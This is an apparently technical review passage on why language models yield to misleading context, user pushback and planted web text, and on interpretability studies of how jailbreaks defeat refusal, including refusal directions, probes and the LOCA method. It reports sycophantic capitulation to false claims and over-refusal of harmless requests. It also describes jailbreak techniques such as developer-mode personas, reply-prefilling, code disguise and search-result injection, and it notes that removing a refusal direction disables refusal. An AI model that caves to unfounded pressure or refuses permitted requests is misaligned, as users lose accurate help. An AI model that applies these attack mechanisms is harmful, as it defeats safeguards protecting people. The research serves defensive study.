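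Both texts about Australia have positive scores, although they move the model in opposite directions. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) fixes this with a score that measures movement towards a chosen target answer. The simplest version is the target's probability with the context minus its probability without it. If the model starts at 70% to 30% with no context and the target is Sydney, the false text scores +0.20 and the true text −0.20. More elaborate versions account for how close the answers are to each other, so a film rating of four counts as closer to five than a rating of two does. In a test with 500 questions about official languages, some false texts made the false answer much more probable without making it the most probable answer.

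Du and colleagues applied their scores to Pythia, a family of open models from 2023, using 122 kinds of fact about real and invented people, places and things. One of the larger models was significantly less susceptible on real names than on invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of open question and 61 of the 122 kinds of yes-or-no question. Susceptibility was only weakly related to how often a name and its answer appeared together in the training data. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank. The model was seldom very susceptible on facts that were common in the data, but its susceptibility on rare facts could be high or low.

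### ClashEval

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested two other predictors, the plausibility of the false claim and the strength of the model's own answer. They wrote 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and birthplaces. Six models answered each question first without a document and then with one in which the researchers had altered the answer, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. GPT-4o accepted a document that changed a man's birthplace from Simferopol to Sevastopol, but not one that changed it to "Simpsonsopolis". In general, the further a false value was from the truth, the less often the models adopted it.

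When its own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. In the three models that supplied output probabilities, preference for the document fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject, for every ten-point rise in the probability of the model's own answer. On some subjects, then, a model that was nearly certain of its answer was only about ten points less likely to prefer the document than one that was very doubtful.

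The standard prompt told the models to use the retrieved text to answer, so a model that repeated the false value was partly following instructions. In a test, GPT-4 favoured the document less when a looser prompt asked for reasonable judgement. All six models are now obsolete, but later work supports the two main patterns.

### Does confidence predict a change of answer?

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran the most controlled test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told them what another model had answered and how accurate that model was. The researchers invented this other model, so they could set its answer and accuracy as they liked. They calculated each tested model's confidence from its output probabilities, rescaled to match how often it was right.

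This design allows a comparison with an ideal reasoner. Let $p$ be the confidence in the first answer and $r$ the stated accuracy of an adviser who disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the confidence afterwards should be

$$p'=\frac{(1-r)\,p}{(1-r)\,p+r\,(1-p)}$$

This is below one half exactly when $p$ is less than $r$. An ideal reasoner should therefore change its answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed far too readily when the researchers hid its first answer from it:

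| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Ideal reasoner changes below a confidence of | Gemma usually changed below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma nearly always changed an answer held with less than 77% confidence when an adviser disagreed, even when the adviser had 50% accuracy on a two-option question, which is no better than a coin toss. Above that threshold, the rate fell steeply.

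Across all levels of accuracy, Gemma changed its answer after 85.0% of opposing advice when its first answer was hidden, but after only 39.2% when that answer was visible, as it would be in an ordinary conversation.

Confidence predicts less well which answers a model will abandon when the questions are more varied. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave four small open models four-option exam questions and replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In about 80% of random pairs of one right answer that Qwen3-4B kept and one that it abandoned, the abandoned answer had the lower confidence. But the model abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence, compared with 13.6% of all its right answers. This may be partly because Lee used raw probabilities, which can overstate how often a model is right. Kumaran and colleagues had to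 scale Gemma's probabilities down considerably.

A single confident answer may also be a lucky guess. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) compares a model's answer to a reasoning puzzle in one conversation with its usual performance on that puzzle. When models correctly answered a puzzle they usually got right, they later conceded in 3.0% of conversations. When they correctly answered one they usually got wrong, they conceded in 38.6%, slightly more than the 34.7% for conversations that started with a wrong answer. The figure for lucky guesses comes from only about 70 conversations, and two models produced 17 of the 27 concessions. The result still suggests a simple test for outsiders, who can ask the question several times without pressure and count how often the model is right.

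*Who Flips?* (2026) reports that models more often abandoned their first answer when it was long or full of hedges. More assertive wrong arguments did not make models change their answers more often. The paper describes length and hedging as correlates rather than causes, since a hard question could lead to both a hedged answer and a later change.

### Obscure subjects, languages and near misses

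Researchers at the University of Arizona tested seven models in long conversations that repeated false statements. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all since superseded. University of Arizona News' *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* reports that all seven were more susceptible to misinformation on obscure topics, and says this implies that more training data on a topic makes a model more resistant. That fits the result for invented names in the Pythia models. But the finding doesn't isolate the effect of training data, because models also tend to have weaker first answers on obscure topics.

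Some models in the Arizona study alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement during a conversation, so their measured results depend on when the tester stops. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable, mostly because the researchers could not reliably interpret its sarcastic answers. Its ranking may therefore reflect the scoring more than the model's behavior.

Language clearly affects accuracy. Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that the researchers in the climate study tested five models in 13 languages. Average accuracy was 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. Kitson reports that the researchers attribute the gaps to the amount and quality of training data in each language.

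These figures measure how often a model knows the answer, not how well it keeps to that answer when challenged. To test resistance, researchers could select questions that a model reliably gets right in both English and Swahili, then raise the same objection in each language. If the model kept its answers equally often in both, language would matter mainly by affecting what the model knows.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports on which questions led 14 models to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when a user's opinion was worded in 21 different ways. Sometimes the user's "wrong" answer named a broader or narrower category than the question asked for, such as "reptile" or "viper" instead of "snake", and models tended to adopt it. A model that accepts "reptile" for a snake has given a less precise answer but not a false one, so scoring it as a failure makes the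 question look more fragile than it is.

Contested questions may have no right answer for a model to abandon. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) therefore separates tasks that have a correct answer from those that don't, and stresses that the rate of changed answers must be compared with a baseline, because some models change their answers without any pressure. For a disputed policy question, a tester could push the model towards one side in half the conversations and towards the other in the rest. If it moves equally far in both directions without being given new arguments, it is following the user. If it moves much further one way, it may have already leaned that way.

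### Why a correlation with confidence is not yet a mechanism

Confidence could predict changes even if the model never used any estimate of its own reliability. Suppose an objection always has the same effect, whatever the question, and subtracts a fixed amount $b$ from the log-odds of the first answer:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-b$$

With $b = 1.2$, an answer that starts at 70% falls to about 41%, behind its rival, while one that starts at 90% falls to about 73% and stays ahead. The threshold is about 77%, the same as Gemma's with the coin-toss adviser. Confidence would predict the changes very well in this case, but only because an answer with a large lead can lose more before falling behind. A model that checked its own confidence before deciding whether to yield could produce the same threshold.

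It is also unclear what "confidence" means. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) measured it in four ways during the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B: the confidence the model stated, the probability of its answer, the probability it gave to that answer being true, and a classifier's score based on its activations. Stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy stayed the same, while the probability of the answer often rose. The classifier's score, trained to predict correct first answers, rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. A claim that confidence protects an answer therefore needs to specify how confidence was measured.

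To test whether confidence causes a behavior or only correlates with it, researchers have to change confidence while keeping the question the same. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this for a related decision, whether to answer a question or decline. They recorded Gemma 3 27B's activations on questions it had answered with high and low confidence, took the difference, and added it to the activations on new questions. The model then declined less often, and subtracting the difference made it decline more often. They had also found that confidence predicted declining far better than other candidates, such as how easily a search could find relevant information.

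This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but it concerns declining to answer, and a model may respond differently to pushback. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the best answer and the option to decline, so the difference they added may partly have represented an inclination to answer. A similar experiment on pushback would need to measure confidence before the objection and check whether raising it protects wrong answers as well as right ones.

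### Correction and capitulation

The climate study challenged only right answers, which made every change an error by design. To judge the overall effect of pushback, a tester has to challenge wrong answers too, since a model should change those. If a model starts with accuracy $a$, abandons a share $k$ of its right answers and corrects a share $c$ of its wrong ones, Lee gives the change in accuracy as

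$$\Delta=(1-a)\,c-a\,k$$

Pushback therefore helps only if $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. Whether it does depends heavily on how much the model can write before it settles on a final answer:

| Model and test | Longest reply (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general exam | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general exam | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
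| Qwen3-8B, general exam | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, general exam | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, science exam | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

The losses for Qwen3-4B and OLMo-2 could be due to chance. OLMo-2's result also illustrates the formula, since its starting accuracy of 76.6% was just above the break-even point of 74.2%.

When Qwen3-4B gave long replies, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and kept most of its right ones. Random switching can't explain this, because the questions had four options, and a model that dropped every wrong answer and picked another at random would correct only a third of them. The user had offered no information, so the improvement must have come from working through the question again.

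Asking a model to reconsider helps less when there is nothing to work out. Tran used short factual questions and asked for brief answers. Qwen2.5-7B had already repeated 81 of its errors once. Asking again several times corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Telling the model the right answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording, but plausible wrong answers from the user also displaced many right ones. In most cases Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 reached the right answer by copying the user's words exactly. A model that copies whatever the user says will be right whenever the user is, so its success in those cases is not evidence of judgement.

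*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) shows the same imbalance. Under pushback, two models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights switched from a right answer to a wrong one about 42% of the time, but from a wrong answer to the right one in only 17 and 19 of 136 attempts. This doesn't prove sycophancy, because a model that doesn't know the answer can drop its first guess and still have no better one.

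Testers can tell whether a model is correcting itself or just giving in by varying the quality of the objection. They could suggest a right answer to one copy of the model and a wrong answer to another, each with a sound argument, a faulty one or none. A model that responds to evidence should accept the right answers more often, and sound arguments should widen the difference. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* reports that, under pressure on arithmetic questions, one model recalculated and corrected itself, while another changed its answer without recalculating.

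In real use, even an objection that gives no reasons can be grounds to reconsider. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and users object to 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Then 60% of the answers that users object to are wrong. In an experiment that challenges every answer, an objection is no evidence that the answer is wrong, so a habit of reconsidering that works well with real users could look like weakness in the test.

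### Planted pages or missing sources?

A model with web search can also give way to something it finds online, with no pressure from the user. Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov of Cornell University studied this in 2026 with agents that search the web and write reports. Antipov (2026) reports in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* that about half of the queries led the agents to sites where users write the content, such as Reddit, Wikipedia and Quora, and that nearly a quarter of all the links went to such sites. The researchers altered the text on its way from the site to the agent, without posting anything false. A short advertisement for a restaurant, inserted into a discussion of food near Austin, was enough to make the model recommend it. The researchers think the models often judge a passage by how closely it matches the query rather than by the reliability of its source.

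The experiment shows that planted text can change an answer. Establishing that planted text changed a particular answer is much harder, as a dispute over Russian propaganda illustrates. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network, a large group of sites that republish pro-Kremlin material. The chatbots repeated the claims about 33% of the time. NewsGuard concluded that the network had gotten its propaganda into AI tools by publishing huge numbers of articles for them to pick up.

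Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disagreed in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They tested four chatbots and found false claims in 5% of the replies and references to Pravda sites in 8%, often with a warning that the source was disputed. In their view, the chatbots cited these sites mainly on subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered, so the problem was a shortage of good sources rather than successful manipulation.

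The two rates are compatible because the studies used different claims, prompts and chatbots. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to spread, and one of its three prompts for each claim imitated a user who wanted to produce disinformation. Neither rate shows the cause, because a chatbot that finds only a Pravda article will repeat the claim under either explanation.

An experiment could separate them by controlling what the search returns. The numbers here are invented and give the share of replies that repeat a false claim:

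| | No reliable article | Reliable article |
|---|---|---|
| No planted page | 3% | 1% |
| Planted page | 40% | 4% |

With this result, both sides would be partly right. The planted page would mislead the chatbot, but only where no reliable source is available, and either removing the page or publishing a good article would solve most of the problem. If the chatbot still repeated the claim 35% of the time with a reliable article available, that would favour NewsGuard's explanation. If it repeated the claim 35% of the time with neither kind of page, the planted pages would hardly matter, and the model might be agreeing with a leading question.

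The reliable article would have to address the claim itself. In Tran's experiments, one retrieved sentence corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors when it contained the answer, but at most 12% when it didn't. General coverage of the war in Ukraine may therefore do little against a specific invented story.

Planted material could also have entered the model through its training data, and changing the search results would not remove it. Testers can check for this by turning off search and comparing models trained before and after the network published a claim. If the claim entered through training, only the newer models should repeat it, and they should do so more often than they repeat equally obscure false claims that the network never published. Outsiders can run these tests on open models. For the commercial chatbots of 2025, they would also need the companies' records of which pages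 each reply drew on and what the training data contained.

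## What differs inside the model when an attack succeeds?

Someone with a model's weights can run a request that the model refuses, run it again with a successful attack added, and compare the activations. The activations always differ because the texts differ, so it is hard to tell which differences made the model comply.

### Reading a property and changing it

A language model processes text in layers. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long, and each layer computes an update from these lists and adds it to them. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a line in this space along which some concept, such as harmfulness, appears to vary.

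The usual way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. Let $h(x)$ be the activations for request $x$ at one layer and one token, $H$ a set of harmful requests and $B$ a set of harmless ones. Then

$$v=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}h(x)$$

Suppose each list of activations has only two numbers, and harmful requests average (3, 1) while harmless ones average (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so only the first number separates them, and a new request at (2.8, 4) looks harmful. Researchers can do a similar job with a probe, a small classifier they train to predict a property from activations.

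Both methods only read activations. To test for a cause, researchers can steer the model by adding a direction to its activations while it runs, as Kumaran and colleagues did with a direction for confidence, or they can remove the part of the activations that lies along the direction. They can also use activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from another input.

A signal in a model's activations can identify harmful requests accurately and still be a poor means of controlling refusals. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tests an attack that writes the start of the model's reply. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, a monitor that read harmfulness from the activations flagged every harmful request under this attack and no harmless ones. When the researchers added the harm direction to the activations during the reply, the best settings brought refusals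 of harmful requests back to between 71% and 83%, but the model also refused 40% to 50% of harmless requests.

Attacks can also stand out inside a model for reasons unrelated to their success. A long role-play prompt will produce different activations from a plain question whether or not the attack works. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found layers where attacks and ordinary prompts separate clearly, but explicitly declined to treat this as evidence that those layers cause the jailbreak.

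### The single refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that in each chat model tested, removing one direction from the activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The researchers concluded that this direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

If so, jailbreaks work simply by lowering the model's activations along the refusal direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) still relied on this account, and found that activations aligned much less with the refusal direction on attack prompts.

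*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) tested the related idea that attacks make a request look less harmful inside the model. It tried 25 types of attack on four now-obsolete chat models. Effective attacks lowered the activations along a harmfulness direction in most of the models, but the size of the drop had no clear relationship to how well an attack worked. An earlier finding also counts against this idea. According to Kumar and Ahuja, a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues found that the activations still marked the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks, though Ball and colleagues note that the study covered only two types of jailbreak.

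Ball and colleagues also calculated a vector for each effective type of attack by averaging the change in activations when they added that attack to a request. Subtracting one attack's vector while the model ran prevented most of the successes, including those of other attack types. On examples that had all succeeded before, average success rates fell below 14% for every vector. A random vector of the same size also cut the success rate, but only to between 57% and 71%, and sometimes because it garbled the reply. The effect across attack types may therefore reflect a shared mechanism, though some of these attacks were evidently so fragile that almost any disturbance would stop them.

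An attack could also work without lowering a refusal signal. *JailbreakLens* (2024) examined attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, and scored how strongly some of them favoured refusing or agreeable words. For one group of attacks, including those that use optimised strings of characters, the refusal score did not fall, but the agreement score rose from −0.02 to 0.98.

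### Harmfulness without refusal, and refusal without harmfulness

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction are different, though the 2024 accounts often treated them as the same. They also argue that some attacks lower the refusal signal while the activations still represent the request as harmful.

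They compared two positions in the prompt: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the whole input, after the markers that close the user's turn. The informative cases were harmful requests that the model wrongly answered and harmless ones that it wrongly refused. At the end of the request, these cases grouped with others of the same harmfulness. At the end of the input, they grouped with others that the model had also answered or refused, so an answered harmful request grouped with answered harmless ones.

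Adding either direction can make a model refuse, so researchers can't tell the two apart by refusals alone. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

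The first half of this test is stronger because "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal, so the harmfulness direction must do more than produce refusing words. The second half is harder to interpret because "No" is both the correct answer and a word that a push towards refusal might produce. A reader commenting on the researchers' summary, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, similarly objected that answering "No" isn't declining to answer. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction may mostly encode refusal words, and that it is an open question whether models represent declining itself.

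In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same two directions to compare three kinds of attack on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They also computed versions of both directions from the first 32 tokens of the reply. Successful attacks on Llama showed the following pattern.

| Attack | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Both during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
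| Rewritten request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

A tester who saw only the replies would record three successful attacks, but each seems to involve a different failure inside the model. Qwen had a similar pattern.

The second row is hard to explain with the single-direction account, because the refusal direction was active and the model complied anyway. A defender of the account could reply that the natural signal was weaker than the one researchers add artificially, or that it came at the wrong layer. Either reply complicates the account, because refusal would then depend on the signal's strength or layer as well as its presence.

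Chua and colleagues conclude from the last column that a model recognises harmful content while writing it, even if it failed to recognise the request as harmful. This conclusion may be too strong, because they found the harmfulness direction for replies by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones. A high score could therefore mean only that the model represents one harmful text similarly to another. Recognition in a stronger sense would require the signal to influence what the model does next, and in these cases it didn't stop the reply.

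They then trained models so that harmful requests and harmful replies activated both directions together. Averaged over their tests, attack success rates fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen. We would expect this drop if the attacks had succeeded because the harmfulness direction could be active without the refusal direction. But the training also included harmful requests paired with written refusals, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the coupling.

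### How many dimensions does refusal have?

Refusal seems to occupy more than one direction, even apart from harmfulness. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation instead of subtracting averages to search for directions that made refusal steadily more likely as more was added, and whose removal affected replies to harmful requests but not to harmless ones.

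They found whole regions of such directions, which they call cones. A cone consists of every combination of a few basis directions $b_1,\dots,b_N$ with weights that are zero or positive:

$$\mathcal R_N=\Bigl\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0\Bigr\}\setminus\{0\}$$

If $N$ is 1, the cone is the earlier single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as $N$ grew. Larger models seemed to support more dimensions, possibly because their activations have more numbers per token (5,120 in the Qwen model with 14 billion weights, against 1,536 in the one with 1.5 billion).

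The basis directions are at right angles to one another, but they may not be separate mechanisms. Removing one direction at an early layer leaves a second untouched at that layer, but later layers combine the activations non-linearly, which can weaken the second direction there. The researchers observed this, so they set a stricter condition called representational independence: removing either direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions approximately met this condition and still affected refusal, and removing several together had a larger effect than removing one.

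An optimiser might find directions that could control refusal but that no real text ever affects. To check, Wollschläger and colleagues successfully optimised text to suppress one of the independent directions, which shows that text can affect that direction. Ordinary attacks may not do so, since this text was built for the purpose. They also acknowledge that they optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

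In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests for help with crime, incomplete questions and tasks that the model can't perform. Most pairs of directions were only moderately similar, with cosine similarities of about 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), and a few were close to perpendicular.

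However, adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The main difference was in how the models refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information. Removing a direction showed more of how they differ. When the team removed the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds almost disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

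This helps to explain how the 2024 experiments could find one direction even if refusal has several causes. If many internal processes lead to a shared final step, triggering that step will produce a refusal whatever the original reason. This also weakens the case that the attacks studied by Ball and colleagues share a mechanism. Subtracting one attack's vector may have countered the others because it made the model more likely to refuse in general, which would work even if each attack had succeeded differently.

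Mistaken refusals of harmless requests may be even more varied. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that capturing 80% of the variation in activations takes more dimensions for these refusals than for refusals of harmful requests. This measure also depends on how varied the requests are, so some of the extra dimensions may come from the requests' subjects.

### Probes on attacks they haven't seen

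If successful attacks shared an internal signature, a probe trained to detect it in some attacks should also detect it in others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* with 10,800 jailbreak attempts, built from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. They ran the attempts on five open models and used an automated judge to label each as a success or a failure. They then trained probes to predict that label from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

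On new examples of methods they had trained on, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for two Llama models and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% of the time for Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The team then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was between 41% and 64% for four of the models, depending on the model and the kind of probe, but 74% to 79% for Ministral, which had no specific safety training.

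Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt. That is plausible, but the probes could have failed for a simpler reason. The methods varied greatly in strength. On Ministral, the median method succeeded on 26% of requests and the best on more than 90%. A probe could therefore do well on familiar methods by identifying the method and predicting its usual result, without detecting why any attack worked. It would then have no basis for predicting the results of a new method, and could easily do worse than chance if that method was strong but resembled a weak one. Testing whether the probes could separate successes from failures within a single method would help to rule this out.

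The team also used the probes to change activations. Their most effective type of probe could raise average compliance with 100 harmful requests from 21.0% to 41.0%, or lower it to 4.8%, so the probes evidently captured something that influences compliance. But these requests contained no attack, so the experiment doesn't show that any particular jailbreak works by changing the same thing. Kirch and colleagues also caution that universal features may exist in a form that their probes couldn't detect.

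### LOCA: explaining one jailbreak at a time

LOCA, which Kumar and Ahuja introduced in May 2026, applies their argument for explaining jailbreaks individually. It starts with a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that the model answers. It then looks for the smallest set of changes to the activations in the jailbreak run that makes the model refuse.

For the result to mean anything to a person, each change has to involve a recognisable concept. Kumar and Ahuja take their concepts from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break activations into simpler parts. A sparse autoencoder turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list $f$, then tries to rebuild them from it:

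$$f=\phi(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

$W_e$, $W_d$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned numbers, and $\phi$ is a non-linear function. Training rewards an accurate copy $\hat h$ but penalises using many entries of $f$ at once, so most entries are zero for any given token. Each entry has its own direction in the original space. People interpret an entry by looking at the texts that activate it most, such as requests for computer code.

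Activation patching requires matching the tokens in one prompt to those in the other. This is easy when two prompts differ by one word, but a jailbreak may be many times longer than the plain request. LOCA adjusts the plain request to the jailbreak's length by repeating its tokens' activations or skipping some. The markers that follow the user's text are the same in both prompts, so they match one to one.

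**Measuring the distance from refusal.** LOCA uses only the probabilities of the reply's first token, because generating a full reply after every possible change would take too long. It compares the first-token distribution of the refused run, $p_o$, with that of the jailbreak run, $p_j$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(p_o\,\|\,p_j)$, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Du and colleagues' persuasion score uses the same sum, but over answers instead of first tokens.

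Suppose the refused run starts with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and the jailbreak run reverses these figures. The divergence is about 1.76. If a change to the activations brings the jailbreak run to 60% "I" and 40% "Sure", the divergence falls to about 0.23.

**Ranking the changes.** A candidate change consists of one token and one concept. The autoencoder for Llama has more than 125,000 concepts, so a jailbreak of 200 tokens offers at least 25 million candidates. LOCA estimates the effect of each without running the model again:

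$$d(i,v)=\bigl[\nabla_{h_{j,i}}D(p_o\,\|\,p_j)\cdot v\bigr]\;\bigl[(h_{o,m(i)}-h_{j,i})\cdot v\bigr]$$

The first bracket is how fast the divergence changes as concept $v$ grows stronger at token $i$ of the jailbreak. The second is how much stronger the concept is at the matching token $m(i)$ of the plain request. If the divergence falls by 0.4 for each unit of the concept, and the plain request has 1.5 units more, the estimated change in divergence is −0.6. The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in the concept. Across 28,000 changes on Llama, estimated and actual effects correlated at 0.81, with the largest errors in the earliest layer tested.

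**Patching and repeating.** LOCA picks the candidate with the most negative estimate and copies that one concept from the plain request into the jailbreak run:

$$\tilde h_j=h_j-vv^{\top}h_j+vv^{\top}h_o$$

With $v$ scaled to length one, this replaces the part of the activations along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. LOCA then recalculates all the estimates before picking again, because one change can make another unnecessary or more effective. In the experiments, the method made up to 20 changes per jailbreak and took about seven seconds.

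Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on four open models, using jailbreaks from the set that Kirch and colleagues built. They say the main comparison, on Llama and Gemma 3, covered 50 jailbreak requests, but elsewhere they report 225 eligible requests for Llama and 140 tested requests for Gemma 3. They counted refusal as restored when the most likely first token matched that of the run in which the model refused.

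| Model | Layers at which refusal returned | Average changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Early layers | 6–8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Layer 36 onwards | 9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Layer 22 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | By layer 10 | 12 |

Two methods from 2025, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted to this task, often failed even after 20 changes. Both average their estimates over all tokens and choose every change at the start. LOCA did worse when Kumar and Ahuja removed its separate estimates for each token and its repeated recalculation, so these two features probably account for much of its advantage. The comparison favours LOCA somewhat, since only LOCA directly minimises the divergence on the first token, which is also where they measured success. But LOCA also did better when they generated full replies for 50 Llama cases after all 20 changes and had a judge score them.

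### A worked case

Kumar and Ahuja explain one attack in detail. The attacker told Llama that it was in a privileged mode for software developers, and then asked for help acquiring firearms illegally.

Two changes at a middle layer restored the refusal. The first, at one of the markers just before the reply, strengthened a concept active on harmful requests. The second, at a punctuation mark near the end of the prompt, weakened a concept active on requests for code. Together they reduced the divergence to 0.04. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the attack suppressed a signal of harm and made the request resemble a harmless programming task.

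This explanation is satisfying because it connects the wording of the attack to its effect. The explanation from an early layer is much less tidy and required five changes. The first weakened a concept with no clear meaning, at a word telling the model to make up whatever it didn't know. The next three weakened concepts associated with website cookies and newsletters, and with descriptions of chemical companies. The last change brought the refusal back by strengthening a concept that is active on harmless questions. If the concept were labelled correctly, strengthening it should have had the opposite effect. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted it.

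### Does restoring refusal show why it was lost?

LOCA's changes cause a refusal, at least as measured by the first token. This doesn't show that they reverse what the attack did, because a different change inside the model could also restore the refusal.

The measure can fail when the reply to a jailbreak starts with the same word as the refusal, which happened in about 10% of successful attacks on Llama and 5.5% on Gemma 2. One such reply began by declining and then answered in a second persona. The divergence in these cases is small from the start, so LOCA has almost nothing to correct, and the test counts the refusal as restored even though the harmful answer may still follow. Kumar and Ahuja note that these cases come mostly from a few types of attack, so researchers can anticipate them.

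The concepts are another weak point. The autoencoders for the two Gemma models learned from general text rather than conversations. Kumar and Ahuja found Llama easier to interpret, and they attribute this to its autoencoder having learned from chat data. Barez and colleagues list further problems with sparse autoencoders in general, including duplicate features and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. A concept that disappears on retraining is a doubtful basis for an explanation, even if the patch works well.

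Copying activations may also transfer the decision to refuse instead of its cause. By the later layers, the activations just before the reply may already contain the model's tendency to refuse. Copying part of them from the refused run would then restore the refusal without touching whatever the attack had changed. Consistent with this, later layers needed fewer changes on Gemma 3, and the changes at middle layers on Llama and Gemma 2 fell mostly on punctuation and on the markers after the request. Early layers are closer to the words of the attack and should reveal more about the cause, but the concepts made the least sense there.

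One of Kumar and Ahuja's own checks adds to the doubt. LOCA worked about as well when they matched the tokens of the two requests at random, so the patches probably aren't restoring the meaning of particular words. The researchers suggest that most tokens in a harmful request carry a similar safety signal. If so, LOCA may often be inserting a general sign of harm, as steering does, but in fewer places. Making the same changes while the model processes a harmless request in the same wrapping would help to settle this. If the model refused that request too, the changes would be pushing it towards refusal in general.

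Even a set of changes that passed this test might be one of many. Suppose a model refuses whenever a total score is above zero, and an attack lowers that score from 4 to −2 by changing four concepts:

| Concept | Contribution before the attack | Contribution under attack | Gain from restoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Illegality | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Suspicious wording | 1 | 0 | 1 |
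| Eagerness to help | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | −2 | 6 |

Restoring any one concept is not enough, since the best choice only brings the score to zero. Restoring two is enough for five of the six possible pairs. Each of those five pairs is a minimal, causal explanation by LOCA's standard, but leaves out half of what the attack did. A method that always takes the largest gain first would report harm and illegality, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the other two concepts played no part.

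Real cases look similar. The firearms attack has two explanations, one with two changes and one with five, and they involve different layers and concepts. They could describe two stages of the same process, but the experiment doesn't establish this. LOCA also chooses one change at a time, so it can miss a smaller set of changes that have a strong effect only when combined.

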